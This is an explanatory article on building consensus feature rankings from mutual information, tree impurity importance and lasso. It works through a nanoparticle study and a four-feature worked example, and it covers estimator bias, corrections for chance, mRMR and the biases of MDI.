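# Consensus feature rankings from mutual information, tree importances and L1-regularised regression

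## What a consensus feature ranking is

A consensus feature ranking orders the variables in a dataset from most to least important by combining the results of several scoring methods. The variables are called features, or predictors, and the outcome they may help predict is called the target. Each method gives every feature an importance score, and sorting by that score produces one ranking per method. A typical combination uses three methods: mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the target; tree-based importance, which comes from models that repeatedly split the data into groups; and lasso, a form of regression that sets the weights of some features to exactly zero.

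Researchers use such lists when they have too many candidate features to study one by one. In genetics, the extreme case, a dataset can hold up to a million gene variants measured on a few thousand people, according to *A Review of Feature Selection Methods for Machine Learning-Based Disease Risk Prediction* (Pudjihartono, Fadason and colleagues, 2022).

### The recipe in one study

Lipid nanoparticles are tiny particles of fat that carry RNA into cells. After injection, most of them collect in the liver, which is a problem for treating other organs. Mehradfar, Sepehri and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning*, looked for the properties that distinguish particles that collect elsewhere. They gathered 476 formulations from 81 published studies and described each one by 808 features, 802 from the chemical structures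 of the ingredients and six from the recipe of the particle, such as the share of each lipid. The target was a yes-or-no label for whether a formulation gave its strongest imaging signal in the liver (239 formulations) or in some other organ (237).

The team trained its models on 80 percent of the formulations and held back the other 20 percent as test data. The split guards against overfitting, in which a model learns random fluctuations in the training data as if they were real patterns and then predicts new cases badly.

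The study used three kinds of model, and all of them recur in work on feature rankings:

- **Logistic regression** is the yes-or-no version of linear regression. Linear regression predicts the target as a weighted sum of the features, with the weights (coefficients) that make the squared errors on the training data as small as possible. Logistic regression converts such a sum into a probability. The version here included an elastic-net penalty, a relative of lasso that can also set coefficients to zero.
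- **A random forest** averages many decision trees. A decision tree splits the data on one feature at a time (is the sterol share above 40 percent?) and predicts from the training cases that land in the same final group. Each tree in the forest grows on a random resample of the data, with a random subset of the features available at each split.
- **Gradient boosting** also combines trees, but grows them in sequence, so that each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. XGBoost, the implementation in this study, is a popular one.

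All three models predicted reasonably well. On the test data, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.839, the random forest 0.866 and XGBoost 0.874. AUC, the usual measure, is the probability that a model scores a random case from one class higher than a random case from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

To score the features, the team used SHAP, a method that divides each of a model's predictions among its features. Averaging the absolute SHAP values over the test formulations gave one importance score per feature and model. The rest was bookkeeping. Mehradfar and colleagues rescaled each model's scores to add up to one, converted them to ranks, took the median of each feature's three ranks, and broke ties by the average rescaled score. These are the top seven:

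| Consensus rank | Feature | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Surface-electronic descriptor of the ionizable lipid (VSA EState5) | 17 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | Share of ionizable lipid | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Surface-electronic descriptor of the ionizable lipid (VSA EState7) | 6 | 20 | 1 |
| 4 | Share of PEGylated lipid | 36 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Share of sterol | 1 | 7 | 9 |
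| 6 | Lowest electronic-state index in the ionizable lipid | 148 | 1 | 7 |
| 7 | Structural complexity of the ionizable lipid (BertzCT) | 735 | 9 | 6 |

The paper describes "substantial agreement" among the models' highest-ranked features, which seems generous. The seventh feature in the consensus is in the top ten for both tree models but ranks 735 of 808 for logistic regression. Several other features in the consensus top 20 share that rank. Tied features received the average of their positions, so 735 is the rank that 147 features tied for last place would get. These are presumably the features whose coefficients the penalty had set to zero, which means the linear model probably did not use the seventh feature at all. It could still come seventh because the consensus uses the median rank and two of the three models are tree models. Any feature that both tree models rank highly will also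 rank highly in the consensus, whatever its rank in the linear model.

The study's next result fits that reading. When the team retrained the models on only the top 20 features, the random forest's test AUC stayed at 0.866 and XGBoost's slipped to 0.851, but logistic regression's fell from 0.839 to 0.724. The list therefore summarised the full feature set well for the tree models but poorly for the linear one. Even the tree models' AUCs may be a little too high, because the team built the list from SHAP scores on the same test formulations it then used to evaluate the list.

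Studies differ in which methods they combine and how. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of predictive models for the hemodialysis adequacy index (Kt/V)*, averaged the ranks from seven methods, including mutual information, both kinds of tree ensemble and lasso, to find what predicts how well a dialysis session clears urea from the blood. A gene study from the same year, *Machine-learning–guided transcriptomic integration identifies GFM1 as a lactylation-related candidate biomarker*, used votes instead of average ranks. A gene got one vote for a nonzero lasso coefficient, one for ranking in the top three of a random forest, and one for ranking in the top three of XGBoost. Of eleven candidate genes, only GFM1 got all three votes.

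### Why analysts combine methods

Researchers use consensus rankings mostly because they distrust any single method. Khreich and Ayoub (2026), in *Predicting wellbeing in empty-nesters*, applied five selection methods to 77 survey variables and kept those that at least three methods picked. Their stated reason was to reduce sensitivity to any one algorithm's assumptions. The idea comes from prediction, where pooling models often helps. Bolón-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos (2019), in *Ensembles for feature selection*, trace it to the assumption that the combined output of several models is better than the output of one.

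There is good evidence for the distrust. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained tree-based, linear and neural models on 24 datasets and compared the SHAP feature orderings only of pairs that made the same predictions. In 35.4 percent of cases, the two orderings had a rank correlation below 0.5. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 when one reverses the other to 1 when they are identical, with 0 for no linear relation between the ranks. Models of the same type tended to agree, and the low values came mainly from pairs of different types, such as a tree ensemble and a linear model. In the paper's example, XGBoost and logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the largest factor is prior convictions in one model and age in the other.

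Tree models and linear models can rank features differently partly because they can represent different relationships. Suppose an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. Trees can capture the product by splitting on both features in turn. A linear model without a product term has to approximate the product, and spreads the weight over education, experience and whatever correlates with them.

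Two scoring methods can rank the same model's features differently. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, fitted one random forest to 731 days of bicycle rentals and scored its features in two ways. Permutation importance shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error rises. Leave-one-covariate-out measures the rise in error when the model is refitted without the feature. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data were in the top six both times, but in different orders.

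Combining the scores would deal with all this if their errors cancelled. Whether they do depends on the kind of error. Suppose that each of $M$ methods estimates the same true importance $t$ of a feature, with a systematic error $b_m$ and a random error $e_m$. The average score is then

$$\bar{s} = t + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} b_m + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} e_m .$$

If the random errors are independent, the last term shrinks as $M$ grows. The middle term may not shrink, because it disappears only if the methods happen to err in opposite directions, and there is no general reason to expect that.

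*Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) analyses importance scores from several models of the same data. Every trained model predicts somewhat worse than the best possible one, and this shortfall biases its importance scores. Averaging the scores across models reduces their scatter but leaves the bias unchanged. The paper proposes averaging the models' predictions instead, then computing importance once for the combined model. For the usual convex error measures, such as squared error, the combined model's shortfall is never larger than the average shortfall of its members.

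The formula also assumes that all the methods estimate the same true importance $t$, which is doubtful when the methods are mutual information, tree importance and lasso.

### Three questions about the same list

People read a feature ranking with at least three questions in mind:

- Which features predict the target?
- Which features carry information that the others lack?
- Which features would change the target if someone altered them?

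Predicting the target and carrying unique information about it correspond to marginal and conditional association. A feature $X_j$ has a marginal association with the target $Y$ if knowing $X_j$ alone helps to predict $Y$, and a conditional association if it still helps once the other features are known. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) treat this as a central distinction between methods in *xplainfi*, a paper on software for computing importance scores. A doctor who wants to know which blood markers go along with a disease is interested in marginal association, but needs conditional association to decide whether the clinic can stop measuring one of them without losing accuracy.

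Marginal and conditional association do not imply each other. If the target is 1 when two fair coins land differently and 0 when they match, neither coin alone helps predict the target, but the two together determine it. Each coin therefore has a conditional association with the target and no marginal one. The opposite case is a proxy, a feature that predicts the target only because it correlates with another variable that matters. The simplest proxy is a noisy copy of an important feature, which is useful on its own but adds nothing when the original is available.

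The dialysis study seems to contain a partial case. A patient's weight before dialysis ranked first by mutual information and thirteenth by lasso, while body surface area ranked second by mutual information and first by lasso. Clinicians calculate body surface area from height and weight, so it already contains most of the information in weight. Two other features in the study's top ten also ranked thirteenth by lasso, which suggests a tie among features with zero coefficients. Averaging over all seven methods put weight second overall, a compromise between a high marginal rank and a low conditional one, and it is hard to say what quantity this measures. Ewald and colleagues state that no importance score can give insight into more than one type of association at a time.

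Whether altering a feature would change the outcome is a causal question, and neither kind of association settles it. Pudjihartono and colleagues explain that neighbouring gene variants tend to be inherited together, so the variant most strongly linked to a disease need not be the one that causes it. SHAP's documentation includes an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, because it is so easy to assume that an informative feature is worth manipulating. The nanoparticle paper offers "actionable design principles" but also cautions that some of its chemical findings are not direct evidence of causality.

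### A small example with known answers

With real data nobody knows the correct ranking, which makes it hard to tell a bad score from a good score that measures something else. An artificial example avoids the problem. Take four features, $X_1$ to $X_4$, each with a standard normal distribution: a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation 0.9, and all other pairs are independent. The target is

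$$Y = X_1 + 0.8\,X_3 + \varepsilon ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of the features. $X_2$ does not appear in the equation. It is a proxy that $X_1$ causes:

$$X_2 = 0.9\,X_1 + \sqrt{0.19}\;U ,$$

with $U$ a further independent standard normal variable. The factor $\sqrt{0.19}$ keeps the variance of $X_2$ at 1. $X_4$ is pure noise.

The variance of $Y$ is $1 + 0.64 + 1 = 2.64$. The last 1 belongs to $\varepsilon$, so no model, however flexible, can predict $Y$ with an average squared error below 1. The answers to the three questions follow directly from the equations:

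| Feature | Predicts $Y$ on its own? | Adds information once the others are known? | Effect on $Y$ of raising it by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| $X_2$ | Yes | No | 0 |
| $X_3$ | Yes | Yes | +0.8 |
| $X_4$ | No | No | 0 |

Only the answer for $X_2$ differs between columns. If you can measure just one of $X_2$ and $X_4$, $X_2$ is the better choice, but once you have measured $X_1$, $X_2$ is as useless as the noise. Setting $X_2$ to a new value does not change $Y$, because $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and $X_2$ influences no other variable.

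The table shows only whether each of the two associations is present. A ranking also needs their sizes, and even the order of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is debatable here, because $X_1$ has the larger coefficient but shares most of its information with $X_2$, while $X_3$ shares none. Three reasonable importance scores put these four features in three different orders. More data would not make the orders agree, since they differ even when each score takes its exact theoretical value.

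## Ranking features by mutual information

The mutual information between a feature $X$ and the target $Y$ is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two were independent, the probability of seeing the values $x$ and $y$ together would be $p(x)\,p(y)$. Mutual information compares the actual joint probability with that product:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} .$$

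For continuous variables, densities replace the probabilities and an integral replaces the sum. The result is in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The score is zero if $X$ and $Y$ are independent and positive otherwise.

Entropy, $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$, measures the uncertainty about a single variable and gives a second way to write the same quantity:

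$$I(X;Y)=H(X)+H(Y)-H(X,Y),$$

where $H(X,Y)$ is the entropy of the pair. A yes-or-no target with equal classes has an entropy of $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats, so no feature can score more than 0.693 against it.

Unlike a correlation coefficient, mutual information detects relations of any shape. For example, if the target is the square of a feature distributed symmetrically around zero, the correlation is zero but the mutual information is large. Taking the logarithm of a feature, or applying any other one-to-one transformation, does not change its mutual information with the target.

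If $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian with correlation $r$, the definition reduces to

$$I(X;Y)=-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2).$$

This gives exact scores for the four-feature example. $X_1$ accounts for 1 of the 2.64 units of variance in $Y$, so its $r^2$ is $1/2.64$. The proxy $X_2$ has an $r^2$ of $0.81/2.64$, and $X_3$ has an $r^2$ of $0.64/2.64$.

| Feature | $r^2$ with $Y$ | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|
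| $X_1$ | 0.379 | 0.238 |
| $X_2$ | 0.307 | 0.183 |
| $X_3$ | 0.242 | 0.139 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 |

The proxy outranks $X_3$. That is no error: mutual information measures marginal association, and on its own $X_2$ does predict $Y$ better than $X_3$.

### Counting, and why it favours features with many levels

In real data the probabilities are unknown. If both variables are categorical, the simplest estimate of mutual information replaces each probability with the share of rows in which the value occurs. This estimate is biased upward, and the bias grows with the number of categories.

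To see where it comes from, start with the entropy of one variable with $m$ categories. In a sample of $n$ rows, the observed share of a category scatters around the true $p$ with variance $p(1-p)/n$. The curve $-p\ln p$ bends downwards, with second derivative $-1/p$, so scatter in either direction lowers its average value, by about

$$\frac12\cdot\frac1p\cdot\frac{p(1-p)}{n}=\frac{1-p}{2n}.$$

Adding this up over the categories gives $(m-1)/(2n)$, the amount by which counting underestimates the entropy. Mutual information adds the entropies of $X$ and $Y$, with $a$ and $b$ categories, and subtracts that of the pair, which has $ab$. The pair's entropy has the largest shortfall and enters with a minus sign, so the total error is positive:

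$$\frac{-(a-1)-(b-1)+(ab-1)}{2n}=\frac{(a-1)(b-1)}{2n}.$$

With a two-class target and 120 rows of data, a pure-noise feature with 2 levels scores about $1/240 = 0.004$ nats on average, and one with 20 levels scores about $19/240 = 0.079$. A balanced yes-or-no feature that matches a balanced target in 70 percent of cases has a true mutual information of 0.082 nats, so the 20-level noise feature would rank above it about half the time.

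Binning has the same problem, because it turns a continuous feature into a categorical one. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, tested binning on artificial data whose true mutual information was known. Narrow bins overestimated mutual information, and wide bins underestimated it because they blur the relation. Some width in between is right, but Ross found no simple way to choose it. The best bins held about 100 rows in one dataset and about 600 in another, although both datasets had 10,000 rows and the same mix of categories.

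### Correcting for chance

The oldest correction, Miller–Madow, adds the missing $(m-1)/(2n)$ back to each entropy estimate. Newer corrections also account for combinations that do not appear in the sample. *To BEE or Not to BEE* (La Torre, Kelly et al., 2025) compared 18 counting-based estimators on random distributions. With 256 possible combinations of values and 128 observations, the mean squared error for mutual information was 0.327 with plain counting, 0.173 with Miller–Madow and 0.023 with the Chao–Wang–Jost estimator. The root-mean-square error was therefore about 0.57 nats with plain counting and 0.15 with Chao–Wang–Jost. With only eight observations, however, plain counting did better than Chao–Wang–Jost.

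Shuffling works for any estimator and needs no formula. The analyst shuffles the target column, which destroys every real relation between the features and the target, and recomputes the scores. After repeating this perhaps a hundred times, the analyst subtracts each feature's average shuffled score from its actual score. In the example, this would lower the 20-level noise feature's score by about 0.079 and the 2-level one's by about 0.004, leaving both near zero on average.

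The subtraction removes the bias from the scores, but some bias remains in the ranking because the scores of features with many levels also vary more. *Ranking by Dependence* (Steck, 2012) gives the standard deviation of the score for independent variables as $\sqrt{d/2}\,/n$, with $d=(a-1)(b-1)$. This is 0.026 for the 20-level noise feature and 0.006 for the other. If a dataset contains dozens of noise features of each kind, nearly all of the highest-scoring ones will have 20 levels, even after the subtraction.

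Dividing by the standard deviation deals with that, but can introduce the opposite bias. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) showed in *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* that standardised scores rank noise features fairly, but favour features with fewer categories or fewer missing values when the relations are real. Their alternative subtracts a high quantile of the chance scores instead of the mean, and the analyst can adjust the quantile. Steck proposes the score $\sqrt{2n\hat I}-\sqrt d$, where $\hat I$ is the counted estimate. It behaves like a standardised score for weak relations and like mutual information for strong ones. With this score, the 20-level noise feature gets about 0 and the useful yes-or-no feature about 3.5. Some correction of this type seems well worth using if most of the candidates are probably noise, as in gene studies.

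### Nearest neighbours instead of bins

For continuous variables, most software now avoids bins and uses the estimator of Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger (2004), in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It treats each row as a point in the plane of $X$ and $Y$ and works in three steps:

1. For each point, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences in $X$ and in $Y$.
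2. Count the other points whose $X$ value lies within that distance ($n_x$), and separately those whose $Y$ value does ($n_y$).
3. Average over all points and compute

$$\hat I=\psi(k)+\psi(n)-\big\langle\psi(n_x+1)+\psi(n_y+1)\big\rangle .$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, many points are close in one direction but far in the other, so the two counts are large. If they are strongly related, points that are close in $X$ are mostly close in $Y$ too, so the counts stay near $k$. With 120 rows and $k=3$, a point with 17 neighbours in each direction contributes about zero to the average, and a point with 5 in each direction contributes 2.3 nats.

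The distance is short where points are dense and long where they are sparse. The estimate also averaged zero for every pair of independent variables that Kraskov and colleagues tried, a property that plain counting lacks. They could not prove this property and called it "very surprising".

Ross adapted the method to a categorical target and a continuous feature. For each row, the adapted method finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest row of the same class, then counts the rows of any class within that distance. If the class is unrelated to the feature, rows from other classes fall within that distance in proportion to the size of their class. If the classes occupy separate ranges of the feature, few rows from other classes do, and the mutual information estimate is high.

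The machine-learning library scikit-learn implements both estimators. According to its documentation, the *mutual_info_classif* function lets the user set the number of neighbours, a random seed, and which features count as discrete. The default of 3 neighbours is in line with the advice of Kraskov and colleagues to use 2 to 4. More neighbours make the estimate steadier but more biased. The seed affects the estimate because the function adds tiny random noise to continuous columns to break ties.

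The setting for discrete features is the one most likely to go wrong. By default, the function treats every column of an ordinary data table as continuous, including yes-or-no answers and category codes. According to the documentation, treating discrete features as continuous will usually give incorrect results. Declaring them as discrete brings back a different problem, because scikit-learn's *_mutual_info.py* handles pairs of discrete variables by plain counting, with no correction for chance. In a table with both kinds of feature and a categorical target, this inflates the scores of categorical features with many levels but not those of continuous features.

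### How accurate the estimates are

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, found "no universal winner" among current estimators. In low dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than variational neural estimators and needed much less computation. This suits feature ranking, which compares one feature with one target at a time. The Kraskov estimator did best there with $k=1$, but true mutual information in the benchmark went up to 10, far above what a typical feature reaches. When relations are weak, more of the error is random scatter, so the usual 3 neighbours, or more, still look sensible for ranking.

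In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate mutual information directly from a dataset, using 625,000 artificial distributions whose mutual information was known. On samples of 10 to 500 rows, the network needed about half as many rows as the next best method to give reliable estimates. It lacks the theoretical guarantees of the older estimators, and its accuracy may drop on data unlike its training set.

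No estimator removes sampling error. Suppose the running example has 120 rows and the variables are known to be Gaussian, so that only $r$ needs estimating. The standard error of the mutual information is then about $r/\sqrt n$, or 0.05 nats for both $X_2$ and $X_3$, which is similar to the true gap of 0.044 nats between them. A nearest-neighbour estimate, which assumes much less, will vary at least as much.

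Very strong relations cause a different error. The Kraskov estimate cannot exceed $\psi(n)-\psi(k+1)$, which grows only like $\ln n$, so measuring $I$ nats accurately can take on the order of $e^I$ rows. *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* (Gorle and Weissman, 2026) derives the error for nearly deterministic Gaussian relations and finds substantial bias even below the ceiling. The worked example in scikit-learn's source code has 50 rows, three features and a target that follows one of them almost exactly. The informative feature scores 2.645 nats, just under the ceiling of 2.646, while the true value is probably above 10. One of the two irrelevant features scores 0.117, which is more than the true value for $X_4$ and nearly as much as the true value for $X_3$. In a ranking, the ceiling can make two features tie when both nearly determine the target.

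### What one-at-a-time scoring misses

A perfect estimator would still leave two blind spots, since the score looks at each feature alone.

Ranking features individually by mutual information misses those that matter only jointly. In the two-coin example, where the target is the exclusive-or of the coins, each coin has zero mutual information with the target, but the pair has 0.693 nats, which is the target's whole entropy. The ranking therefore puts both coins at the bottom with the noise features.

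Scoring pairs of features would find them, but the nanoparticle study's 808 features form 326,028 pairs, and larger groups soon become too numerous to list. *TCMI*, a paper on a related dependence measure, also notes that estimated mutual information tends to rise with the size of the feature set, regardless of the underlying relation, so groups can outscore single features by chance. Under the counting formula, two yes-or-no noise features scored as one four-level feature have three times the bias of either alone.

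The second weakness is that the ranking ignores redundancy between features, so ten copies of the same column all get the full score. In the running example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ score 0.238 and 0.183 nats separately, but together they provide only 0.238 nats of information about $Y$, exactly as much as $X_1$ alone. Keeping only the top two features would retain both and drop $X_3$.

### Penalising redundancy

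Minimum-redundancy maximum-relevance, or mRMR, is the standard reply to duplication. It builds the ranking one feature at a time. The first place goes to the feature with the highest mutual information with the target. After that, each remaining feature $X_j$ gets the score

$$I(X_j;Y)-\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{X_k\in S} I(X_j;X_k),$$

where $S$ is the set of features already chosen, and the highest score takes the next place.

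In the running example, $X_1$ ranks first. The mutual information between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.830 nats, so the score of $X_2$ falls to $0.183-0.830=-0.647$. The score of $X_3$ stays at 0.139, which puts it second. In the third round, the penalty on $X_2$ halves because it is averaged over the two chosen features and $X_3$ has no mutual information with $X_2$. This raises the score of $X_2$ only to $-0.232$, so the noise feature $X_4$, which scores 0, ranks third.

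So mRMR ranks pure noise above the proxy. This does no harm here, because both are useless once $X_1$ is known. But the penalty counts all the overlap between two features, including overlap unrelated to the target, so a feature that largely repeats $X_1$ but adds some new information about the target could also rank below noise. mRMR also doesn't help with exclusive-or, because each coin has zero relevance and zero redundancy, whether or not the other has been chosen.

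The evidence that mRMR improves predictions is mixed. Bauer and Baranowski (2026), in *Bayesian and Classical Feature Ranking for Interpretable BLDC Fault Diagnosis*, ranked up to 26 features to detect faults in electric motors from 184 observations. When they used all 26 candidates to distinguish healthy motors from damaged ones, mRMR's best ten features gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in each class) of 0.908, against 0.906 for lasso's best ten. But in three of the six comparisons, mRMR did best when it kept every feature. Its reported stability in those cases is perfect because selections that contain every feature are always identical.

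Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2025), in *A Copula Based Supervised Filter for Feature Selection*, compared filters on a diabetes survey of 253,680 people. Their filter, which ranks features in the same order as a plain rank correlation with the target, led to a higher AUC than either mutual information or mRMR. Mutual information can detect any form of dependence, but this evidently does not guarantee a better ranking.

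### Conditioning on the other features

Conditional mutual information addresses both blind spots directly. It measures what $X$ adds about $Y$ once a third variable, or a whole set of variables, $Z$ is known:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X,Z)+H(Y,Z)-H(X,Y,Z)-H(Z).$$

The second coin has a conditional mutual information of 0.693 nats with the exclusive-or target when the first is known. An exact copy of a feature has zero conditional mutual information with the target when the original is known. In the Gaussian example, a feature's score is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(V_3/V_4)$, where $V_3$ is the variance of $Y$ that remains when the other three features are known and $V_4$ is the variance that remains when all four are known.

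| Feature | Mutual information | Place in mRMR | Conditional mutual information given the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.238 | 1 | 0.087 |
| $X_2$ | 0.183 | 4 | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0.139 | 2 | 0.247 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 3 | 0 |

$X_3$ now comes first because knowing $X_1$ removes variation in $Y$ that had partly hidden the effect of $X_3$. The value for $X_1$ drops to 0.087 because it overlaps with $X_2$.

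Conditional mutual information is hard to estimate. With counting, conditioning on a variable with $c$ categories multiplies the bias by $c$, to about $c(a-1)(b-1)/(2n)$. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so with 120 rows most combinations never occur and the bias formula no longer holds. Nearest-neighbour estimators also exist, including for mixtures of discrete and continuous variables, but neighbours are far apart in high dimensions. *MCIR* (2026), which builds a feature score on conditional mutual information, uses the nearest-neighbour estimator only in low or moderate dimensions.

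Mutual information estimators can fail even on a small problem. La Torre and colleagues studied a short program that classifies triangles by their three sides, estimating how much information one side gives about the output when the other two are known. From the same 500 runs, plain counting gave 0.004 nats and the Chao–Shen correction gave 0.127.

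## Ranking features by impurity decrease in trees

A decision tree chooses the feature for each split by comparing numbers based on impurity, and the same numbers give an importance score with almost no extra computation. Impurity measures how mixed the target values are within a node, the group of cases that has reached a given point in the tree. For a numerical target, impurity is usually the variance. For a yes-or-no target coded as 1 and 0, the variance is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of 1s. It is 0.25 for an even mix and 0 if all the cases have the same value. For two classes, the Gini index, a common choice for classification, is exactly twice this variance, so it ranks features in the same order.

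A split divides the $n_t$ cases in node $t$ between a left and a right child, according to one feature. It lowers impurity by

$$\Delta(t)=\mathcal I(t)-\frac{n_L}{n_t}\,\mathcal I(t_L)-\frac{n_R}{n_t}\,\mathcal I(t_R),$$

and the tree chooses the split with the largest decrease. The impurity importance of a feature, or MDI (mean decrease in impurity), adds up the decreases at all the nodes that split on it. Each decrease counts in proportion to the share of the $n$ training cases that reach the node, and the result is averaged over the $M$ trees of the forest:

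$$\mathrm{MDI}(X_j)=\frac1M\sum_{\text{trees}}\;\sum_{t\text{ splits on }X_j}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t).$$

### Two splits by hand

If a node has ten cases, five with target 1 and five with target 0, its impurity is 0.25. A split on feature A sends four of the 0s to the left and the other six cases, five 1s and one 0, to the right. The left node is pure. The right node has impurity $\tfrac56\cdot\tfrac16=0.139$, so the decrease is $0.25-0.6\times0.139=0.167$.

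The tree then splits the right node on feature B, which separates the single 0 from the five 1s. Impurity there falls from 0.139 to 0. Six of the ten cases reach this node, so the weighted impurity decrease for B is $0.6\times0.139=0.083$.

A therefore has an MDI of 0.167, and B has an MDI of 0.083. They add up to 0.25, the target's total variance, because every final group is pure. But B's score depends on a single case, and B may well be a noise feature that happened to have an unusual value there.

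### What MDI measures with unlimited data

MDI began as a heuristic, and for a long time there was no theory of what it estimates. Louppe and colleagues found an answer in 2013 for an idealised forest, which Sutera, Louppe and colleagues (2021), in *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests*, restate and extend. All the features and the target are categorical, and a split creates one branch for every category. The trees are totally randomised: each node uses a feature picked at random from those not yet used above it, until none are left. Impurity is entropy, and both the data and the number of trees are unlimited. With $p$ features, the importance of $X_j$ is then

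$$\mathrm{MDI}(X_j)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\frac{1}{\binom pk\,(p-k)}\sum_{|B|=k} I(X_j;Y\mid B),$$

where $B$ runs over all sets of $k$ other features.

When a case reaches a node that splits on $X_j$, its values for some set $B$ of other features are already known from the splits above, so the average decrease is the information about the target that $X_j$ adds to $B$. Because the order of the features is random, $X_j$ is equally likely to take any position. MDI therefore averages, with equal weight on each position, the information that $X_j$ gives about the target on its own, the information it adds to one other feature, to two, and so on up to all the others.

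MDI therefore mixes marginal and conditional association. In the two-coin example, each coin gives no information alone and 0.693 nats once the other is known, so each has an MDI of 0.347, the average of the two.

The last column below shows the formula's scores for the running example. The columns for "others" leave out $X_4$ because it adds nothing in any combination and does not affect the other scores.

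| Feature | Alone | Given one of the others (average) | Given both others | MDI by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.238 | 0.201 | 0.087 | 0.175 |
| $X_2$ | 0.183 | 0.130 | 0 | 0.104 |
| $X_3$ | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.247 | 0.206 |
| $X_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$X_3$ ranks first, even though $X_1$ has a larger coefficient in the equation for $Y$, because importance is split between $X_1$ and its proxy $X_2$. The importance of $X_2$ is more than half that of $X_1$.

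Sutera and colleagues show that these scores are Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a team's earnings. Each member receives the average amount by which earnings rise when they join, taken over all the orders in which the team could assemble. Here the rule divides the information that the features give about the target, whereas SHAP applies it to a model's predictions. The scores add up to the total information, 0.485 nats in the example, and a feature scores zero only if it adds no information to any combination of the other features.

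A real forest trained on these Gaussian data may not match the figures. Its trees split each node in two at a threshold, usually measure impurity by variance, and choose the best of several features at each node instead of a random one. The impurity measure seems to matter least, since with variance the formula gives 0.595, 0.405, 0.640 and 0, which is the same order. Choosing the best feature matters more because a strong feature can then keep a weaker one out of the tree. Sutera and colleagues point out that a score of zero then no longer proves that a feature is irrelevant.

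### When ordinary forests give sound scores

*Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* (Scornet, 2020) gives the clearest positive result for trees that choose their splits in the usual way. Suppose the features are independent and the target is a sum of terms, one per feature, plus noise. If the trees have limited depth, so that many cases remain in each final group, the MDI of a feature approaches the variance of its term as the data grow. This is the natural way to divide the explained variance. In the running example without $X_2$, the scores should approach 1 for $X_1$ and 0.64 for $X_3$.

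All three conditions matter. Correlated features make the division of importance ambiguous, and so do interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In the example of the two coins, splitting on either coin first leaves both children evenly mixed, so the decrease is zero, and the splits on the other coin then get the full 0.25. A tree therefore gives all the importance to whichever coin it splits on second. Scornet finds a similar ambiguity when the target is a product of features. Two equally good trees can divide the importance differently, and the feature used later can get the larger share. A single tree's scores therefore mean little here, though averaging over many trees evens them out for the coins.

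Practitioners break the condition on depth more often than the others, because they normally grow a forest's trees until the leaves are pure or nearly so. Depth is one of three sources of bias in MDI, and the other two can also occur in shallow trees.

### More split points, more chances to fit noise

A continuous feature offers up to $n_t-1$ ways to split $n_t$ cases, while a yes-or-no feature offers only one. An unordered feature with $c$ categories offers up to $2^{c-1}-1$, which is 7 for four categories and 524,287 for twenty. The tree keeps the best split, so a feature with more possible splits is more likely to produce a large impurity decrease by chance.

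If feature B is continuous noise, the odd case has the lowest or highest of the six values with probability 1/3, and one threshold then isolates it. If B is a fair yes-or-no feature, a split isolates the odd case only if the other five cases all have the opposite value, which has probability 1/32. With ten noise features of each kind, the probability that at least one isolates the case is 98 percent for the continuous features and 27 percent for the yes-or-no features.

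The best-known demonstration is by Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They simulated 120 cases with five features: a continuous one and four categorical ones with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. The target was a coin flip unrelated to any of them, so a fair score would have given all five the same average importance. Over 1,000 runs, MDI gave much higher average importance to the continuous feature and those with many categories.

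The team then made the two-category feature informative, so that 30 percent of cases in one category and 70 percent in the other had a target of 1. Its average MDI rose only slightly, and it still did not stand out from the noise.

Permutation importance did better in the same simulation. It was centred on zero for uninformative features, whatever their number of categories, but it varied more for features with many categories. The trees use these features more often and closer to the top, so shuffling them changes more predictions, for better or worse. A noise feature with 20 categories could therefore still rank first on a single dataset. Unscaled permutation importance ranked the informative feature first in 93 percent of runs when the signal was strong, but in 19 percent when it was weak (45 against 55 percent), which is no better than picking one of the five features at random.

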